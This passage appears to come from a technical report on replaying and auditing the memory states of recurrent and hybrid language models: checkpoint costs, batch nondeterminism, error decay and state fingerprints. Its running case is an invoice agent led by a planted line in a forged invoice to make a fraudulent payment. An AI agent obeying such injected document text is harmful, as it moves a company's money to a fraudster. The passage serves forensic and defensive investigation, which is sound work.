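Step 3 keeps the rerun on the original history, because if the model sampled its outputs again, one different word could change everything after it. Reading known tokens is also much faster than writing new ones. Wang and Wang (*FrontierReplay*, 2026) measured a reading time of about 54 microseconds per token for a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on one GPU. At that rate, the 45,000 tokens before the fraudulent payment would take about 2.4 seconds, although attention layers slow down as the context grows.

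For step 5, the investigator needs the memory as it was at token 40,000, just before the planted line. She can truncate a transformer's KV cache there, but not a recurrent state. *HiState* (2026) describes the same problem in servers that reuse earlier work, which have to recompute the whole prefix if there is no checkpoint, even if the KV cache is still there.

From token 40,000, she can run the test described earlier, in which the agent regenerates its own outputs, to measure the line's total effect. If she feeds in the logged outputs instead, she measures only the influence that did not pass through the agent's notes, such as a trace of the line in the recurrent state. In both tests, replacing the line with harmless text of the same length keeps the remaining tokens the same distance apart.

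### How often to save the state

A checkpoint shortens the replay. If a state takes $B$ bytes and the operator saves it every $c$ tokens during a run of $T$ tokens, then

$$\text{storage} \approx \frac{T}{c}\,B, \qquad \text{longest replay} = c \text{ tokens}$$

The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model's state takes 10.5 MB at two bytes per number. The table compares it with Kimi K3's 434 MB recurrent state over a million-token run.

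| Tokens between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage, Mamba | Storage, Kimi K3's recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 976 | 10.2 GB | 424 GB |
| 4,096 | 244 | 2.6 GB | 106 GB |
| 16,384 | 61 | 0.64 GB | 26 GB |
| 65,536 | 15 | 0.16 GB | 6.5 GB |

The Mamba column leaves out the convolution buffers. Pythia 2.8B, a transformer of similar size, has 32 layers, each of which stores a key and a value of 2,560 numbers per token. Its cache takes 327,680 bytes per token, so a million tokens would take 328 GB if the model could read that many. This is 128 times the size of the Mamba checkpoints saved every 4,096 tokens.

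Checkpoints compare much less favourably with the KV cache in a hybrid. K3's compressed KV cache takes about 28 GB for a million tokens, and saving its recurrent layers every 4,096 tokens would take almost four times as much. The operator would also have to keep the cache, because the attention layers cannot continue from token 36,864 without their entries for the earlier tokens. Saving states very often takes a lot of storage even for a small hybrid. *Marconi* (2024) reports 17.4 GB for a single sequence of 10,000 tokens on a model with seven billion parameters.

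In a single investigation, checkpoints save little time. Replaying 4,096 tokens at the speed Wang and Wang measured takes 0.2 seconds, and replaying a million takes about a minute. Checkpoints are more useful as evidence, because they come from the original run and the investigator can compare her replay with them.

A few well-placed checkpoints may therefore be better than evenly spaced ones. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (2026) examines where to put a limited number of checkpoints to minimize recomputation for later requests. Wang and Wang found that 79% to 100% of the text that later requests could reuse ended at the boundary of an earlier turn in the conversation. An auditor would save checkpoints before consequential actions. For an agent on K3 that makes 50 payments a day, saving the recurrent states before each payment would take 22 GB a day.

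Servers already save recurrent states to speed up later requests, but an investigator can't count on finding them. The software in Wang and Wang's tests had room for only 105 to 208 checkpoints and replaced old ones as new requests arrived.

Wang and Wang also found a fast way to produce a checkpoint in the middle of a long input. The software logs the inputs of the recurrent layers over a short stretch, then recomputes only the recurrent updates. This is about 14 times faster per token than rerunning the nine-billion-parameter model, and the resulting states matched the originals bit for bit. The logged inputs would make a poor permanent record because of their size. For the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, they take 363 KiB per token, compared with about 32 KiB for the KV cache and four bytes for a token identifier.

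To get identical bits, Wang and Wang also had to record where the original run had rounded the state to its storage format, and round at the same places. A token log does not contain this information.

### Why a rerun gives different numbers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the representable numbers just above 256 are two apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258.

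A GPU adds long sums in blocks, and the batch size affects how it divides them. Servers process many users' requests in one batch, so the invoice agent's numbers depended on how many other customers were using the server at that moment. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that calls this varying load the primary reason language-model services give different answers to the same prompt. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation.

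The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change a word when two candidates have nearly equal scores. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traces one case in which a score at the 280th generated token changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of two candidates and changed the rest of the text. When the researchers changed the requests that shared a batch with a prompt, the complete output stayed the same in only 52.6% of comparisons. In a separate set of 188 requests for function calls, which an agent could use to order a payment, two produced a different call.

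In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, they usually had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

Fixing the batch size does not remove every source of variation. Qi and colleagues got different texts from repeated runs of a single request on an NVIDIA H100 until they switched off one attention routine. The type and number of GPUs also matter, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) notes that two programs can each give the same result every time and still produce different results from each other. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism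 in LLM Inference* (2025) found that higher precision can reduce the differences but offers no guarantee.

This affects an auditor's replay less than an ordinary rerun. She feeds in the logged outputs, so a near-tie between tokens can't change the text, and the recovered state differs from the original only by accumulated rounding error. To test the planted line, she runs the agent many times with and without it, and the rounding error is small compared with the ordinary variation between samples. She needs a bit-identical state mainly to prove that the log, weights and software are the originals.

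### What exact repetition costs

Developers can remove the effect of batch size with batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch. These routines are slower because they give up some of the GPU's parallelism. Gond and colleagues found that a batch-invariant matrix multiplication reached 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard version.

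Gond and colleagues instead generate text the fast way and check it afterwards. The software reruns short stretches of recent tokens in batches of a fixed shape, and if a token differs, it returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. A hybrid model would also need a saved recurrent state to return to, which their method does not address.

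Qi and colleagues use the standard routines unchanged but keep the batch shape constant, so the protected request always has the same row, width and batch size, whatever the other requests contain.

| Approach | Reported cost | Condition for identical results |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant routines in vLLM | one test took 42 seconds instead of 26 | same hardware and software |
| Batch-invariant routines in SGLang | throughput fell by up to 56% in Gond and colleagues' test | same hardware and software |
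| Checking and correcting afterwards | grows with the share of requests that need it | fixed shape for the checks |
| Fixed batch shape | 0.5–0.8% more latency than ordinary batching in PyTorch | same hardware, software, precision and batch size |

The first row comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of the Thinking Machines result. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a lower overhead of about 34% for SGLang after further engineering. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* fixes the whole order of additions so that different types of GPU can also produce the same results.

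The operator has to choose one of these methods before the incident. If the agent was running on an ordinary server when it made the payment, nobody can reproduce the exact bits later without knowing the shape of every batch that included its requests. An operator could use exact repetition only for agents that move money, since the overhead can be limited to the requests that need it.

Gond et al. and Qi et al. tested only transformers. For hybrids, Wang and Wang compared their own system with standard vLLM, and 92% of the outputs matched token for token. They attribute the mismatches to near-ties and changing batch shapes.

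### Whether small errors fade or grow

Suppose a replayed Gated DeltaNet matrix differs from the original by an error $E$, and both then process the same inputs. Subtracting one update from the other gives

$$E_t = \alpha_t\, E_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$$

With keys of length one and gates between zero and one, this step cannot make the error larger. At a decay gate of 0.999, an error halves about every 693 tokens, and less than 1% remains after 5,000 tokens. Each token adds a new rounding error, but the total levels off, as in Feng and Meng's bound for a rounded estimate. At this decay, the total stays below 1,000 times the error of a single step.

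In a whole model, an error in the first layer's state changes the second layer's inputs, keys and gates. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) traces changed words to small losses of precision that build up from layer to layer. Errors persist where a state component hardly decays, as Chung and colleagues found for models that track shuffled objects. A deeper memory network can enlarge them because its updates are non-linear.

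Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past*, tested a far larger error than rounding. To avoid storing checkpoints, they rebuilt each recurrent state from scratch by replaying only a sample of recent positions, and kept the KV cache intact. Qwen3.5-4B kept 100% of its normal score on one group of long-document tests and 99.7% on another after replaying at most 128 positions. OLMo-Hybrid-7B depended more on older text. On a test that requires following variables through 16,000 tokens, it kept 38.5% of its score with 16 positions and 91.8% with 512.

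Wang and Wang reimplemented this method because its code was not public, and found larger losses than Liu and colleagues did. On Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy at tracking variables fell by 13–17% for inputs of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, and only 33% of outputs had identical tokens. Liu and colleagues measured a loss of about 1% on a similar test with the 4B model. The difference may come from the model or the reimplementation.

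Approximate replay serves an investigator poorly even where it preserves scores. With the settings Liu and colleagues used for a 27-billion-parameter model, a replay covers roughly the last 4,096 tokens. For the payment at token 45,000, it would start at about token 40,900, after the planted line, so the rebuilt recurrent state would be missing the contribution she is looking for.

### Checking a replay against fingerprints

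An operator can store a 32-byte cryptographic hash of the state instead of the state itself. The hash changes completely if a single bit of the state changes, so it can confirm an exact replay, but a mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was a rounding difference or a missing document.

A numerical fingerprint makes this distinction. The operator multiplies the state, written as one long vector $s$ of $n$ numbers, by a random matrix $P$ with $r$ rows at right angles to one another and of length one. The distance between two fingerprints then indicates the distance between the states:

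$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P s - P \hat{s} \rVert^2 = \frac{r}{n}\,\lVert s - \hat{s} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the replayed state. A fingerprint of 1,000 numbers takes 4 KB, so storing one every 4,096 tokens adds about 1 MB to the 4 MB log of a million-token run. If the first ten fingerprints agree to within rounding and the eleventh does not, the investigator knows that the replay went wrong in the 4,096 tokens between the tenth and the eleventh. She can look there for a missing tool reply or an unrecorded change to the context.

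*DiFR* (2025) applies such projections to a transformer's activations to check whether a provider ran the model it claims to run. The method could distinguish a version with weights rounded to four bits from the original almost perfectly after two output tokens. A second method, which uses no stored activations, compares the output tokens with those a trusted copy would produce under the same random seed. It needed about 300 tokens to do equally well. Nobody has shown the same results for recurrent states, but they are also vectors, and the projection works the same way on them.

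Comparing outputs gives weaker evidence about memory. *Validating Hybrid-State Cache Recovery for GLM-5.3-Flash with vLLM and LMCache* (2026) warns against treating a finite run of matching tokens as proof that two states are equal. The states may differ in ways that have not yet affected the output.

Fingerprints can also expose changes to the log. If someone removes the forged invoice from the log before handing it over, the replay will produce a different state. A plain hash of the log would expose the same edit with less computation, so state fingerprints are most useful when the weights or the software are in doubt. Either check works only if the person who edits the log can't also replace the stored hash or fingerprints.

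### Running the updates backwards

Researchers once tried to build recurrent networks that could recover their own past states. Training such a network normally means storing its state at every step, and MacKay, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Reversible Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted to recompute those states instead. They divided the state into two halves and updated each with the help of the other. One half $h$ changes according to

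$$h_t = z\,h_{t-1} + (1-z)\,g \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h_{t-1} = \frac{h_t - (1-z)\,g}{z}$$

The network computes both $z$, which lies between zero and one, and $g$ from the other half and the current input, so it can recompute them when it runs backwards.

On a real computer, the reversal fails because multiplying by $z$ discards digits. Halving a fixed-point number, for example, drops its last bit. Dividing by $z$ cannot restore the lost digits, and it enlarges any existing error. With $z = 0.999$, an error grows by a factor of about $10^{67}$ over the 155,000 tokens between the payment and the end of the agent's day. A forward replay multiplies by $z$ instead, so errors shrink.

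MacKay and colleagues first tried networks that discard nothing. These had to keep enough in the state to reconstruct their whole input, even for a task as simple as repeating each token one step later, and they could not match ordinary networks at modelling language. The researchers then let the network forget and stored what it discarded. In theory, multiplying by $z$ discards $\log_2(1/z)$ bits per number, but in practice they needed about twice that much storage. When they limited the loss to at most two or three bits per number per step, they used 10 to 15 times less memory than storing every state would, with similar accuracy. Training took two to three times as much computation.

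A 10- to 15-fold memory saving on 32-bit numbers still requires storing 2.1 to 3.2 bits per number at each token. For a state the size of Mamba's, this would be 1.4 to 2.1 MB per token, hundreds of thousands of times the size of the token. Modern layers with slow decay would discard fewer bits. But the reversal also needs the input at every step, so an investigator would still need the log, and with the log she can replay the model forwards.

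### Models that keep their own past states

Memory Caching, the design that saves a copy of the recurrent memory after each segment of text, stores past states because the model itself benefits from them. Behrouz and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. For each token, the layer combines what it reads from the current memory and from the saved copies:

$$y_t = \gamma_t^{(s)} M_t^{(s)}(q_t) + \sum_{i<s} \gamma_t^{(i)} M^{(i)}(q_t)$$

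Here $M^{(i)}$ is the memory saved after segment $i$, and $s$ is the current segment. The weight $\gamma_t^{(i)}$ depends on how similar the current token is to the average of the tokens in segment $i$. A variant that uses less compute reads only the few most similar segments.

The saved copies help the model find details. In the hardest test, a model had to retrieve a long random identifier, similar to an account number, from 16,000 tokens of other text. Titans, a design with test-time training, found it 21.2% of the time without the saved copies and 32.2% with them, compared with 40.8% for a transformer.

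An auditor would gain checkpoints at known positions without asking the operator for anything extra. What each checkpoint contains depends on how its segment begins. In one version of the design, a segment starts from the memory the previous one left, so each saved copy covers everything up to that point. In the other, each segment starts from a separate initial memory, so its copy contains only that segment's writes. With the second version, the auditor could look for the planted line in the memory of the segment around token 40,000, without writes from later segments on top of it. The weights $\gamma$ at the time of the payment would show which segments the layer drew on, with the same caveat that applies to attention weights.

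Behrouz and colleagues save these copies to improve the model's answers, so a server need not keep them once the conversation is over. In the simplest variant with a matrix memory, the weights $\gamma$ are all equal, and the software can add the saved matrices into one, which removes the separation between segments. Storage grows as in the checkpoint calculation above, since each segment adds one full memory.

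### Fast weights that carry over between users

Replay is hardest when an operator never resets the memory. If the invoice agent's fast weights keep learning from every customer, a replay needs everyone's earlier inputs in the order the updates took effect, because later writes can overwrite earlier ones. If several conversations update the weights at the same time, the operator also has to record how the updates interleaved, because separate logs for each conversation don't show that order.

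The log would still be manageable. A service that processes 100 million tokens a day produces 36.5 billion tokens a year, or 146 GB of identifiers. Replaying a year's log at Wang and Wang's rate would take one GPU about 23 days. More GPUs would not speed this up much if the memory is a deep network, because each conversation starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Daily checkpoints the size of K3's recurrent state would limit the replay to about an hour and a half and would take up 158 GB a year.

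Such a checkpoint recovers the state but doesn't show how it arose. If the weights already favoured the fraudster's account that morning, the investigator would need the earlier inputs to find out who had caused this. The company using the agent cannot get other customers' documents, so only the operator could do this search.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses a slower form of this problem in systems that developers retrain periodically. Update opacity arises when users cannot tell why a system now gives a different output for the same input. The paper names a lack of usable records of the changes as one cause. A developer who releases a new version every few months can archive each one, but fast weights that learn from every conversation produce a new version each time. An operator could avoid the problem by giving each customer separate fast weights or by resetting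 them after each conversation.

### Deleted and expired logs

A customer may ask the operator to delete personal data from a log. If the deleted passage was in the middle of the agent's history, an exact replay can no longer continue past that point. The state that came after the passage and every later checkpoint may still contain traces of it.

To remove the passage's traces, the operator can restore a checkpoint from before the passage and replay the rest of the log without it. If users share weights, this means replaying everything any of them has sent since. Subtracting the passage directly is unreliable. Plain linear attention sums its writes, so in principle the operator could subtract the deleted tokens' own terms, but the terms from later tokens would still reflect the passage's effect on the layers below. Under the delta rule, later writes also alter the deleted tokens' terms.

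A state cleaned of personal data is no longer the state that produced the model's actions. Deleting the traces therefore destroys evidence that an investigation may need, but keeping the old checkpoint means keeping the personal data. The operator can at least leave a marker in the log that gives the length of the gap and the date of deletion, so that an auditor does not mistake the shortened log for a complete one.

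Logs that expire from the oldest end cause less trouble for replay, because the operator can save a checkpoint where the remaining log begins and replay any later moment from there. A purely recurrent model has an advantage here, since its checkpoint needs only one fixed-size state, however much text came before it. For a transformer, the operator would have to keep the KV cache for all the deleted tokens still in the context, and the methods of Luo and colleagues could turn much of that cache back into text. With the recurrent model, the text from before the checkpoint is lost, except for whatever someone can recover from the state.

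Replay also requires the original weights, which a provider can withdraw. After that, a customer can still read a complete log but cannot replay it. A newer model could process the same tokens, but its state and its response to the planted line could differ from the original model's.

### A state without its history

The investigator with only the 434 MB file from the end of the day can also try to rebuild the log from the company's e-mail archive, the suppliers' copies of their documents and the bank's records. If she replays the rebuilt log and the result matches the file to within rounding, she has good evidence that the recent part of the log is right. The replay also needs the agent's own outputs, and its hidden reasoning is probably lost.

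Even a close match is weaker evidence about the morning. If every component of the state lost 0.1% of its contents per token, then after 160,000 tokens about $10^{-70}$ of the planted line's original contribution would remain, far below the rounding error. But some components may decay much more slowly, and the line may have changed later writes. She can test whether the line still affects the final state by replaying the rebuilt log with and without it, while holding the later text fixed. If the two final states differ by more than rounding error, she can check which one is closer to the file. If they don't, she cannot determine from the file whether the agent read the line.
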